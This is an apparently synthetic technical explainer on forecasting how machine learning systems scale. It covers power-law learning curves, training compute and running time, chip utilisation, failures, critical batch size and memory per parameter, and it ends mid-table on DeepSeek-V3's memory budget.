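# Assessing how learning systems scale: extrapolating compute, memory and data needs, and where extrapolation fails

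## What it means for a learning system to scale

A machine learning system is a program that gets its behaviour from data instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. Making such a system larger and giving it more data usually improves it but also makes it more expensive. Developers of the largest systems cannot afford to build the full-size version several times to find out whether it works, so they build small versions, measure them and extrapolate. The *scalability* of a learning system is how its resource needs and performance change as the model and its dataset grow.

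Most of the learning systems discussed here are neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called *parameters*. Model size is usually measured by the number of parameters, N. Training sets their values, and *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes how this works for a language model. The parameters start out random. The model receives a stretch of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next *token* (a word or piece of a word). The training program computes how poorly those probabilities predicted the text that actually followed, then adjusts every parameter slightly to make that text more probable. Dataset size is usually measured by the number of tokens processed in this way, D.

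The *loss* measures how far off the model's predictions are. If the model gave the token that really came next a probability of 1/8, the surprisal is −log₂(1/8), or 3 bits, and the loss is the average surprisal over all tokens. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Forecasters care about the loss on text that was not in the model's training data. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, uses the equivalent term perplexity, which is the loss with the logarithm undone, so a loss of 3.37 nats per word is a perplexity of 29, the same uncertainty as a choice among 29 equally likely words. For a program that sorts images, the error is usually the share it gets wrong. Loss is a narrow measure, but Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the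 text-prediction stage before any further training.

One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. *Training compute*, C, is the total number of FLOP in a training run.

Whether a learning system "scales" depends partly on how much memory and compute it needs at a given size, which an engineer can mostly calculate before running anything. A billion parameters at four bytes each occupy 4 gigabytes, and ten billion occupy 40. Compute grows with the product of model size and data, according to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), so training a model ten times larger on ten times the data takes about a hundred times the compute.

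The size a system needs to reach a given performance cannot be calculated from its design. Nobody can derive, from the design of a speech recogniser, the error rate it will reach when trained on ten times as many recordings. Someone has to train several versions, plot the results and assume the curve continues. A system can scale well by the first standard, with costs that grow in an orderly way, and still be a bad investment because the extra size barely improves its performance.

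### The power law and its straight line

The curve that researchers most often find is a power law. Suppose a system's error falls as the amount of data raised to the power −0.3:

$$\varepsilon = a\,D^{-0.3}$$

To halve the error, the data must grow by a factor k for which k^(−0.3) = 1/2, so k = 2^(1/0.3), or about 10. A developer with a million examples needs ten million to halve the error and a hundred million to halve it again. The power is called the *exponent*, and it determines the factor by which the data must grow for each halving.

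Taking logarithms of both sides gives

$$\log \varepsilon = \log a - 0.3 \log D,$$

which is the equation of a straight line with slope −0.3. On a graph where each step along either axis multiplies by ten, the measurements therefore line up, and a forecaster can lay a ruler through them and read off the error at a size that nobody has tried.

Real errors rarely head for zero. Some text is unpredictable and some images carry the wrong label, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a basic *scaling law* with a floor:

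$$L(C) = L_{\infty} + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here C may stand for compute, data or model size, and L∞ is the *irreducible loss*, which remains however much of them is added. Only the loss above this floor follows a straight line on log-log axes. If the error is 20%, the floor is 5% and the exponent is still 0.3, reaching 10% means cutting the reducible part from 15 points to 5. That threefold cut takes about 39 times the data, compared with 10 times if there were no floor. Far above the floor, the curves with and without it look alike, so small experiments may give little sign of it.

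### From learning curves to scaling laws

Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, trace learning curves, in the sense of plots of performance against experience, to Hermann Ebbinghaus, who in 1885 counted the repetitions he needed to memorise lists of nonsense syllables. But in machine learning, a learning curve usually plots error on new examples against the number of training examples.

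Cortes, Jackel and colleagues (1993), in *Learning Curves*, used such plots to plan training. They worked at AT&T Bell Laboratories on networks that read handwritten digits, and they had to decide whether to train a new design for three weeks on the full database of 60,000 images. As the training set grows, error on new images falls towards an unknown floor, *a*, while error on the training images rises towards the same value. If both approach *a* at the same rate, their sum stays constant at 2*a* and their difference follows a power law with no floor. On logarithmic axes, the sum and the difference both form straight lines, which give the floor, the amplitude and the exponent.

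After training on 12,000 images, Cortes and colleagues could predict that the new network would beat the old one. They extrapolated lines through three measurements and forecast that its error at 60,000 images would be less than half that of the old network. The full training run agreed well with the forecast. They also warned against testing every candidate at one small dataset size and keeping the winner, because learning curves can cross. In their illustration, the best of three classifiers at 10,000 examples is no longer the best choice once the database exceeds 15,000.

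Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu applied the method to modern networks in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They used roughly 50 years of processor time on translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They shuffled each dataset, cut it into portions that doubled in size (0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on), searched for the best-fitting model for each portion, and scored every model on the same held-back examples. They found power laws in all four fields. The last column below applies the calculation above to their exponents, assuming the line continues that far.

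| Task | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | −0.309 | 9× |
| Speech recognition | −0.299 | 10× |
| Translation | −0.128 | 225× |
| Predicting the next character | −0.094 | 1,600× |
| Predicting the next word | −0.066 | 36,000× |

Existing theory had mostly predicted exponents of −0.5, where halving the error takes four times the data, or −1, where it takes twice the data. Better designs did not improve the exponent. Two quite different networks for predicting words had nearly the same exponent, and a change of optimiser (the rule for adjusting parameters) lowered the character model's curve by about 5% without changing its slope. The exponent did change with the error measure, going from −0.309 to −0.488 when the group counted an image as correct if the right label was among the model's top five guesses.

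A model of fixed size eventually stops benefiting from more data. A speech network with 1.7 million parameters levelled off at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours. To keep improving, the model has to grow with the data, though more slowly. For predicting words, the best model size grew in proportion to the dataset size raised to the power 0.69.

*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) derives the exponents for text, which were unexplained in 2017, from two measurable properties of the text. First, uncertainty about the next token falls roughly as n^(−γ) when the model uses n preceding tokens. Second, the statistical link between tokens n places apart weakens with distance, so a model needs on the order of n^(2β) tokens of training data to detect it. More data thus lengthens the context that the model can exploit, and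 the loss above the floor falls as D^(−γ/2β) for D training tokens, which matches measured curves. This fits the 2017 finding that the task sets the exponent, though *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* lists exceptions in which the exponent also depends on how the network learns or how researchers prepare the data.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) traces the research from here to the language-model studies of 2020, which popularised the name "scaling laws", and those of 2022, which supplied the formula most developers still use.

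### One projection from end to end

A forecaster who has one curve for data and another for model size can calculate the computing resources needed to reach a target level of performance. Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos (2019) did this for five tasks in *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*. Their word-prediction example is the easiest to follow.

The best model of the day had a loss of 3.37 nats per word after training on 768 million words. As a target they chose 2.48, close to the lower bound on the unpredictability of English that Claude Shannon had estimated in 1951. With an exponent of −0.066, the data must grow by

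$$(3.37/2.48)^{1/0.066} \approx 100,$$

which means 77 billion words. Model size grows as data to the power 0.68, and 100^0.68 is about 23, so the model goes from roughly one billion parameters to 23.8 billion.

From there on the calculation is about cost. The group had profiled real training runs and found that, for all but small models, compute per training sequence grows in proportion to the parameters: 481 FLOP per parameter for this network. At 128 sequences per step, one adjustment of the large model takes about 1,444 trillion FLOP. Memory grows in proportion too, at around 12 bytes per parameter, and came to 272 gigabytes, when the processor they assumed held 32. That processor would need 115 seconds per step and, by their estimate, about 84 years for a single pass through the data. (The 84 years imply about 26 words per sequence, whereas 481 FLOP per parameter corresponds to sequences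 of 80. Full sequences would bring the figure down to about 27 years.)

Across the five tasks, the projected requirements were 33 to 971 times more data and models 6.6 to 456 times larger. One pass through the data on a single processor would take 84 days for image classification, which looked feasible, but 9,600 years for the character model.

An error in a constant in this chain's resource calculations changes the answer by the same factor, and anyone can check the constant. The learning curve is much more sensitive to error. The other word-prediction network in the 2017 study had an exponent of −0.070 instead of −0.066. With that exponent, the same formula gives a data requirement of 80 times instead of about 104, and with the correspondingly smaller model, total compute falls by more than a third. The target also lies near the estimated floor, which the formula leaves out. If Shannon's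 estimate is about right, the real curve flattens before it reaches the target, and the true requirement is larger, perhaps without limit.

### What the projection takes for granted

The 2019 calculation holds only under four assumptions, and most later projections share them.

A scaling study varies size while keeping the architecture, optimiser, data mixture and training schedule the same. Hestness and colleagues assumed recurrent networks, which read text one word after another, for all the language tasks, and conceded that they could not foresee which designs would matter later. Language models now typically use a different design, the transformer, so the requirements they projected were for a design that the field stopped building. Some settings still need retuning as size changes. In the 2017 experiments, the word models began to drift off the trend line at 10% of the dataset, and raising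 the batch size (how many examples go into each adjustment) and the learning rate (how big each adjustment is) usually closed much of the gap. Without that retuning, the group could have mistaken a badly adjusted model for the end of the trend.

Extrapolating a learning curve to a hundred times more data also assumes that the new data will resemble the old. In Viering and Loog's formal definition, every training example is drawn independently from the same fixed distribution, and the Baidu group shuffled its datasets to approximate this. If a developer runs out of good text and turns to worse text, the measured curve no longer applies. *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws* (2025) calls a steady supply of same-quality data an ideal scenario and adds that repeating old data can also change the curve.

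These curves also rely on the idea of a finished model, since every point records the error at the end of a single training run on a fixed dataset. Many systems have to keep acquiring skills after that run. For robots whose skills are stored in their trained parameters, *Teach and Grow* (Nie, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes a "retraining tax": an unfamiliar object requires new data, another training run and a check that the old skills survived. An estimate of the resources needed for one run leaves this out, and in *continual learning*, where training has no fixed end, there may be no final run to estimate.

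Finally, the small scale and the large one must lie in the same regime, meaning the same straight stretch of the curve. Hestness and colleagues divided the curve into a flat stretch where the model can only guess, a power-law stretch, and a second flat stretch near the irreducible error. Their image classifiers did no better than chance with fewer than about 25 pictures per category, so a forecaster who had only those runs would have concluded that data does not help. Some curves do not fit this pattern. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a database of learning curves from standard classification problems, records cases in which error rises with more data or falls irregularly, and finds them more common than researchers had thought. Rescaling the inputs fixes some of these cases. Neural networks trained on large datasets have mostly had more regular curves, but a straight line through the small runs is evidence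 only about the range those runs cover. A bend beyond that range shows up only when someone trains a larger model and the result misses the line.

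## Projecting training compute and running time

The amount of arithmetic in a training run follows almost entirely from the model's size and the number of training tokens. For a transformer, the usual estimate is

$$C \approx 6ND.$$

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) estimated training compute by counting the operations in each part of the network. Running time also depends on how quickly the chips perform those operations, which is much harder to predict.

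### Where the six comes from

Nearly all of a transformer's parameters are in large matrices. To process one token, a chip multiplies each parameter by an input number and adds the product to a running sum. With two operations per parameter, a forward pass, which produces the prediction, takes 2N FLOP per token for a model with N parameters.

The backward pass then works back from the error. For every matrix multiplication in the forward pass, it needs two of the same size, as Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) explain in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*. One computes how the error depends on a layer's parameters, which the optimiser uses to adjust them. The other computes how the error depends on the layer's inputs, which is used to repeat the calculation for the previous layer. Together they take 4N operations per token, and the forward pass takes 2N, so training takes 6N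 per token.

The rule also fits older designs. Hestness and colleagues found 481 FLOP per parameter for their word model, which is about six FLOP per parameter for each word in a sequence of 80.

Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

$$C = 6 \times (7\times10^{10}) \times (1.5\times10^{13}) = 6.3\times10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

If each chip completes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, 10,000 chips complete 4 × 10¹⁸. The run takes 1.575 million seconds, or about 18 days.

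### Which parameters to count

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer holds many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. Compute depends on the *active* parameters, the ones that a given token passes through. Beam, a model from the company Reflection, has 501.3 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection trained it on 23.8 trillion tokens and calculated compute from the active parameters, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Putting the full parameter count into the formula would give 7.2 × 10²⁵, about 21 times too much. Beam has seven times as many parameters as the model in the example above and saw more data, yet it needed about half the compute. (The chips still have to hold all the experts in memory.)

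A language model's embedding and output tables cause a smaller discrepancy. The embedding table turns each incoming token into a list of numbers, and the output table turns the last layer's result into a probability for every possible token. Looking up a row in the embedding table takes almost no compute, while the output table requires a full matrix multiplication. Kaplan and colleagues left both tables out of N. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) include the output table and a term for attention in N but leave out the embedding table, so that 6ND stays exact.

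Whether the count includes the output table matters mainly for small models. A model with 12 layers, a width of 768 (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token) and 50,257 possible tokens has 85 million parameters in its layers and another 39 million in its output table. Omitting the table leaves out almost a third of the compute. In a 70-billion-parameter model with the same vocabulary, it leaves out about 0.6%. This could have been a serious problem for forecasters, who fit their curves to small models, but Lourie and colleagues tried six ways of counting and got a reasonable scaling law from each.

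### Long contexts

Attention is the operation in which the model compares each token with the tokens before it. Those comparisons use no parameters, so 6ND leaves them out, and their cost grows with the context length, the number of tokens the model processes as one sequence. Kaplan and colleagues put the forward pass at

$$2N + 2\,n_{\text{layer}}\,n_{\text{ctx}}\,d$$

FLOP per token, where n_ctx is the context length and d the width. A standard transformer has N ≈ 12 n_layer d² parameters, so attention adds a fraction

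$$\frac{2\,n_{\text{layer}}\,n_{\text{ctx}}\,d}{24\,n_{\text{layer}}\,d^2} = \frac{n_{\text{ctx}}}{12\,d}.$$

A model with 87 layers and a width of 8,192 has about 70 billion parameters. At a context of 8,192 tokens, attention adds 8% to the compute and extends the 18-day run to nearly 20 days. At 131,072 tokens it adds 133%, and the run would take more than 42 days if every training sequence were that long. Developers generally use much shorter sequences for most of training, so a forecaster should apply the correction to each stage separately.

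Teams also disagree about how to count attention compute. A token attends only to earlier tokens, on average half the sequence, but a widely used formula from Google's PaLM model, given in *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023), counts the whole sequence and so doubles the estimate. At 131,072 tokens the correction would be 267% instead of 133%, so two teams could report very different efficiency for the same run.

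### Utilisation

*Utilisation* is the share of a chip's theoretical peak speed that goes into the model's own arithmetic. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) gives the standard definition:

$$U = \frac{\text{tokens per second} \times \text{FLOP per token}}{\text{peak FLOP per second}}$$

Nvidia's H100, a common training chip, has a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second for 16-bit numbers. The 4 × 10¹⁴ in the example is therefore about 40% utilisation. The running time is inversely proportional to it:

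| Utilisation | Useful FLOP per second per H100 | Days for 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 5.4 × 10¹⁴ | 13 |
| 40% | 4.0 × 10¹⁴ | 18 |
| 20% | 2.0 × 10¹⁴ | 37 |
| 15% | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ | 49 |

Real runs cover this whole range. ByteDance reached 55.2% with a 175-billion-parameter model on 12,288 chips, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). Beam's training ran at 21% in steady operation and at 13.7% when Reflection lengthened the context to 32,000 tokens. Mixture-of-experts models tend to do worse because the router splits each batch among the experts. Each matrix multiplication is then smaller, and the chip spends more of its time fetching parameters from memory.

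The 2019 projection by Hestness and colleagues shows how far off an assumed utilisation can be. They estimated 84 years on one chip by assuming it could achieve 80% of peak. When they modelled the chip's limited fast memory, utilisation fell to 46%. Spreading the work over 1,024 chips reduced it to 34%, and splitting the model's layers across 2,048 chips, which memory limits required, reduced it to 14.5%.

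A utilisation percentage measured on one type of chip does not carry over to another. *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training* (Fernandez, Wehrstedt et al., 2024) compares the same training job on Nvidia's A100 and its newer H100. Utilisation fell from 59.67% on the A100 to 40.77% on the H100, because arithmetic speed had more than tripled while memory and the links between chips had become only about 50% faster. Multiplying by the published peaks gives 186 trillion useful FLOP per second on the A100 and 403 trillion on the H100, so the H100 was 2.2 times faster in practice, against 3.2 times on paper. Reflection measured Beam's 21% utilisation against a peak of 2,250 trillion, so each chip was doing about 470 trillion useful FLOP per second, more than the H100 in that comparison despite the lower percentage.

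Some reported utilisation figures are also wrong or not comparable. Many training programs save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them during the backward pass. If a program recalculates everything, the chip performs 8N operations per token, and counting them all overstates utilisation by a third. For mixture-of-experts models, the measuring tool in *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) uses the active parameter count, or the total if the active count is missing, which for Beam would inflate the result about 21-fold. The "GPU utilisation" reading in monitoring software is a different quantity and can stay high while a chip is mostly waiting for data.

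### Communication between chips

Doubling the number of chips would halve the running time if throughput per chip stayed the same. *Parallel efficiency* is the throughput per chip on the large cluster divided by the throughput per chip on a small one.

The most common way to divide training among chips is data parallelism, where each chip processes its own examples and all the chips combine their results before updating the parameters. In the variant that Fernandez and colleagues tested, each chip also stores only part of the model and has to fetch the other parameters from the rest of the cluster during every step. These exchanges take longer as the cluster grows, while the amount of arithmetic on each chip stays the same. With a 7-billion-parameter model and two examples per chip, the exchanges could run in the background on up to 128 H100s, but on larger clusters the chips had to wait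 for them to finish.

Going from 128 chips to 2,048 cut throughput per chip by 37%. With 16 times the chips, the system did about 10 times the work. Power draw per chip fell only from 658 to 620 watts, so the electricity bill grew almost in proportion to the number of chips.

In that experiment, the batch size grew with the number of chips. When the group kept the batch size at 32 examples and increased the number of chips from 16 to 256, utilisation dropped from 40% to less than 15%, so 16 times as many chips made training less than six times faster.

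Part of this loss is avoidable. Tensor parallelism, which splits individual matrices across chips, raised throughput on 2,048 chips by 53%. Pipeline parallelism gives different layers to different chips, but the later layers have to wait for the earlier ones. With p stages and a batch cut into m pieces, a simple schedule leaves each chip idle for a fraction

$$\frac{p-1}{p-1+m}$$

of the time. Eight stages and 32 pieces waste 18%, and eight stages with eight pieces waste 47%. Better schedules can remove most of this idle time, though they also need the batch cut into enough pieces.

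Newer chips have the same problem. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites the case of Solar Open, a 102-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. When its developers went from 16 to 60 servers, throughput fell from 5,500 to 4,267 tokens per second (presumably per chip), and they had to change how they distributed the model to recover the lost speed. Two unrelated software fixes sped up training by 13.7% and 14.5%, about the margin of error many forecasters would allow for the whole projection.

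Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated how far training could grow if engineers divided the work in the best possible way. For a three-month run on 2024 hardware, they estimate that utilisation starts to fall at around 10²⁸ FLOP, about 1,600 times the example above, and that training reaches an absolute limit near 10³¹ FLOP. The limit exists because some operations must happen one after another, and each takes at least about 9 microseconds, including the time for messages between chips. One training step of the 87-layer model therefore takes at least 3 milliseconds, however many chips share it. With 4 million tokens per step, the example needs 3.75 million steps, so training would take at least about three hours.

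That floor does not matter for an 18-day run, but it rises as models get deeper and need more steps. The 10²⁸ estimate is rough because it varies with the square of the batch size and the inverse square of the number of layers. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph find that more optimistic assumptions could raise it by about three orders of magnitude. It is also an upper bound because real software does not divide the work ideally, and Fernandez and colleagues measured the resulting efficiency losses on a few hundred chips.

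### Failures and slowdowns

Chips that train one model together work in lockstep, so one broken part usually stops them all. The operators then restart from the last saved copy of the model and repeat the training done since it was saved.

Meta had 466 interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,000 chips, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Of these, 419 were unexpected, and about 78% of those came from confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Training still made progress more than 90% of the time, which implies that Meta lost less than 17 minutes per interruption on average. If training makes progress 90% of the time, the 18-day example takes 20 days.

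Failure rates do not rise in proportion to the number of chips. *TrainMover* (2024) cites an average of 7.9 hours between failures for jobs on 1,024 chips and 2.7 hours for the larger Llama 3 job. If the chips in both had been equally likely to fail, the Llama 3 job would have stopped every half hour. Clusters differ in their hardware and in how well they are maintained, so a forecaster needs the failure record of the particular cluster. Recovery matters as much as the failure rate. On 9,600 chips, ByteDance logged 38,236 explicit failures in three months, but training was still productive 97% of the time.

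Some faults slow a run without stopping it. *TrainMover* cites measurements in which competing tasks and network problems slowed training by 34.59% on average. Restarts can also slow a job after it is running again. Beam's utilisation was 21% in steady operation but 18% when Reflection included the warm-up after each restart. Such losses can more than double the length of a run. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) describes a run that should have taken about 25 days at its measured utilisation but took about 57.

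### The critical batch size

In each training step, the chips process a batch of tokens, average the adjustments calculated from them and update the parameters. The next step cannot start until the update is finished, so the easiest way to use more chips is to enlarge the batch. While the batch is small, doubling it halves the number of steps needed. Once the batch is large enough, the average is already precise and more tokens barely improve it. The *critical batch size* is roughly the size at which this happens.

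Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, gives the standard formula, which dates from 2018. If reaching a certain loss takes K steps and D tokens, then

$$\left(\frac{K}{K_{\min}}-1\right)\left(\frac{D}{D_{\min}}-1\right)=1,$$

where K_min is the number of steps needed with enormous batches and D_min the number of tokens needed with tiny ones. The critical batch size is D_min/K_min. A run at that size takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of tokens. With a batch four times larger, it takes 1.25 times the minimum steps and five times the minimum tokens. The number of steps has fallen by 37.5%, and the compute has risen 2.5-fold.

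Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured the critical batch size directly. They took saved copies of two language models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, from various points in training. From each copy they started several short runs with different batch sizes, trained each on 2 billion tokens, and looked for the largest batch that kept the loss within 0.01 of that from smaller batches. The critical batch size was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or 17 million tokens. Both models followed a similar pattern, so a small model may be enough to find the critical batch size for a large one. The group started with a small batch size, doubled it twice during training, and trained the 1-billion model to a slightly better loss in 43% fewer steps. Another method, which needs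 less compute and estimates the critical batch size from how much the gradients vary within a batch, gave values several orders of magnitude too low.

The threshold grows with the amount of training data. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a fitted rule of 22.91 × D^0.47 tokens, where D is the number of training tokens, then subtracts 20% as a safety margin and rounds down to a power of two. For 15 trillion training tokens, the rule gives 36 million, or 17 million after the margin and rounding. This is a long extrapolation, since the study applied the rule only up to 152 billion tokens. The threshold also depends on the training recipe. For 10.4 billion tokens the rule gives about 1.2 million, but in *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), which uses a different optimisation method, a batch of 2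 million raised loss by only 0.004.

In experiments with AdamW, the usual optimiser, the best batch size grows with the amount of training data, whereas the 2018 formula implies that the smallest batch is always best. Schaipp fits the best size, in tokens, as 0.667 × D^0.566, where D is the number of training tokens. For 15 trillion training tokens, this gives a batch of 19 million, while a rival rule he lists, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, gives 100 million. The two rules therefore differ about fivefold on how many chips the run could use well.

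In the example, each chip processes about 950 tokens per second. With a batch of 17 million tokens, 10,000 chips get about 1,700 tokens each and finish a step in 1.8 seconds. With 100,000 chips, each would get only 170 tokens per step. The engineers would have to either split sequences and matrices more finely, with the communication overhead described above, or exceed the critical batch size and waste compute.

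The conflict is sharper when a developer trains repeatedly on the same data. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, found that small batches give a lower loss in this case, probably because their noise reduces memorisation. As an illustration, she extrapolated to a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens about 214 times over. By the 6ND rule, that takes 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which 100,000 chips could perform in under nine months at the speed assumed above. But the best batch size can use only 6,144 chips, so the run would take 22.6 years. Min stresses that this goes far beyond her experiments, which stopped at 1.5 billion parameters. In a simulation of a model of that size, using eight times as many chips with the same batch size made training 2.7 times faster.

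### Checking a projection

The first thing to measure is the number of tokens per second that each chip processes, using the real model at the real context length. This one number already includes attention, recalculation and waiting, so the running time follows without any count of FLOP:

$$\text{time} = \frac{D}{\text{chips} \times \text{tokens per second per chip} \times \text{productive share of time}}$$

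For the example, 15 trillion tokens on 10,000 chips at 952 tokens per second, with 90% of the time productive, gives 20 days.

The measurement has to cover at least two cluster sizes, with the larger as close as possible to that of the planned run, because a figure from a single server includes almost none of the communication overhead. Fernandez and colleagues timed 60 steps and discarded the first 10. A test that short is enough to measure speed, but to predict failures a forecaster needs weeks of logs from the same cluster.

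The FLOP count then serves as a check. Multiplying the measured speed per chip by 6N and dividing by the chip's peak gives the utilisation. A result well above 60% would exceed every measured figure quoted here and suggests that someone has counted inactive experts or used the wrong peak. A very low result suggests a communication or memory bottleneck, or a context so long that 6N leaves out much of the work. If speed per chip is lower on the larger of the two clusters, it will probably fall further on an even bigger one.

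The projection can also fail when throughput matches the forecast. If a larger-batch run has a higher loss than a small-batch run after the same number of tokens, even with the learning rate retuned, the batch has probably passed the critical size. The chips are then processing tokens on schedule, but the model will need more tokens than the forecast allowed.

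## Projecting memory

A training run can be affordable in compute and still fail within seconds because the model does not fit in the chips' memory. Four things fill that memory. The *weights* are the current values of the parameters, and the *gradients* record how the error depends on each of them. The *optimiser state* is a set of running averages that the optimiser keeps for each parameter. *Activations* are intermediate results of the forward pass that the backward pass needs. Weights, gradients and optimiser state grow with the number of parameters, while activations grow with the amount of text a chip processes at once. (Systems that keep learning may also store past examples, usually outside the chips.)

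### Sixteen bytes per parameter

The usual memory estimate comes from *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019), which counts the bytes needed for training with Adam, the most common family of optimisers. For each parameter, Adam keeps an average of recent gradients and an average of their squares. In mixed-precision training, chips do most of the arithmetic with 16-bit numbers, which take 2 bytes each. The optimiser also keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, because many updates are so small that a 16-bit number would round them away.

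| Item | Bytes per parameter |
|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 |
| 16-bit gradients | 2 |
| 32-bit copy of the weights | 4 |
| Average gradient | 4 |
| Average squared gradient | 4 |
| Total | 16 |

A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs

$$16 \times (7\times10^{10}) = 1.12\times10^{12}\ \text{bytes},$$

or 1.12 terabytes. That would fill fourteen 80-gigabyte chips and leave no room for activations. The 16-bit weights alone take 140 gigabytes, so someone who judges a model by the size of its download will underestimate its training memory at least eightfold. Using 32-bit numbers throughout gives the same total, since *Mixture of Training* (2026) counts 4 bytes for weights, 4 for gradients and 8 for the two averages.

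For a mixture-of-experts model, the full parameter count applies, so Beam's 501.3 billion parameters would take 8 terabytes at 16 bytes each.

In plain data parallelism, every chip holds a complete copy of all this. Rajbhandari and colleagues proposed dividing it among the chips instead, which engineers call *sharding*. With d chips, the memory per parameter on each chip is

- 4 + 12/d bytes if the chips divide only the optimiser state,
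- 2 + 14/d bytes if they also divide the gradients,
- 16/d bytes if they divide the weights too.

With 64 chips, the 70-billion-parameter model takes 293 gigabytes per chip if the chips divide only the optimizer state, 155 if they also divide the gradients, and 17.5 if they divide the weights as well. Only the last option fits on 80-gigabyte chips. It increases communication between chips by half, while the other two add none.

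### Lower precision and other optimisers

Developers have since reduced the 16 bytes in several ways. DeepSeek stored Adam's two averages as 16-bit numbers and saw no loss of quality, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), but kept 32-bit gradients and a 32-bit copy of the weights. That comes to 14 bytes. Muon, a newer optimiser, keeps one average instead of two (*Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, 2026), which would reduce 16 bytes to 12.

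*M+Adam* (2026) lists a version of Adam that needs 8 bytes because it keeps no 32-bit copy of the weights. This version rounds each update up or down at random, so that small changes are preserved on average. The survey *Low-Precision Training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a scheme that needs only 6 bytes, with the gradients and one of the averages stored as 8-bit numbers.

| Recipe | Bytes per parameter | Memory for 70 billion parameters | 80-gigabyte chips |
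|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-precision Adam | 16 | 1,120 GB | 14 |
| Adam with 16-bit averages, 32-bit gradients | 14 | 980 GB | 13 |
| Muon with 32-bit average | 12 | 840 GB | 11 |
| Adam with 16-bit weights and random rounding | 8 | 560 GB | 7 |
| 8-bit scheme | 6 | 420 GB | 6 |

Muon has worked in large training runs. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), it matched or beat Adam on mixture-of-experts models with 30 and 72 billion parameters. Moonshot AI has used it to train a trillion-parameter model, though *Dion3* (2026) attributes that success partly to small weight matrices and a convenient way of dividing the work.

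Published figures do not always count the same things. *MegaTrain* (2026) gives a minimum of 12 bytes for mixed-precision Adam because it leaves out the 32-bit copy of the weights, so its figure for a 70-billion model is 840 gigabytes instead of 1,120. The saving can also be small compared with everything else in memory. When the researchers behind *PC Layer* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model, each chip peaked at 65.9 GiB with Adam and 64.1 with Muon, a difference of under 3%. (A GiB is about 1.07 gigabytes.)

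### Activations

Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, added up the results that each part of a transformer layer has to keep for the backward pass. With 16-bit numbers, one layer needs

$$s\,b\,h\left(34 + \frac{5\,a\,s}{h}\right)\ \text{bytes},$$

where s is the sequence length in tokens, b the number of sequences processed at once, h the width and a the number of attention heads, which are copies of the attention operation that run side by side. The 34 covers the matrix multiplications and other steps whose memory grows in proportion to the text. The second term comes from attention and grows with the square of the sequence length.

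A common layout for a 70-billion-parameter model has 80 layers, a width of 8,192 and 64 heads. For a single sequence of 8,192 tokens, the term 5as/h is 320. Activations across the whole model then take about 1,900 gigabytes, more than the weights, gradients and optimiser state combined.

Engineers avoid most of this by *recomputation*, which means discarding activations and calculating them again during the backward pass. Full recomputation keeps only each layer's input, at 2sbh bytes per layer, which comes to 11 gigabytes here plus working space for one layer at a time. Korthikanti and colleagues found that it increased running time by 30–40%, so the 18-day run from the previous section would take about 24 days.

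*Selective* recomputation discards only the attention results, which take up a lot of memory but need little arithmetic to reproduce. The formula then loses its second term, and the example needs 183 gigabytes. For GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model, this cuts activation memory by 70% and adds 2.7% more arithmetic. Widely used attention programs such as FlashAttention now do something similar automatically, so most current projections can leave out the second term and keep the 34.

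Splitting the model across chips does not always reduce activation memory. Tensor parallelism can divide it by the number of chips that share each matrix, so eight chips would hold 23 gigabytes each in the example. Pipeline parallelism gives each chip fewer layers, but the chip with the first layers has to start several pieces of the batch before the first one returns, to avoid sitting idle. With p stages, it stores activations from 1/p of the layers for p pieces at once, which takes as much memory as storing them from all the layers for one piece.

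A large model's actual budget shows how these parts combine. NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) gives the memory per chip for DeepSeek-V3, which has 685 billion parameters, on 256 chips:

| Component | Memory per chip |
|---|---|
| Weights and gradients | 36.4 GB |
| 32-bit weights and optimiser state | 32.1 GB |
| Activations | 131.0 GB |
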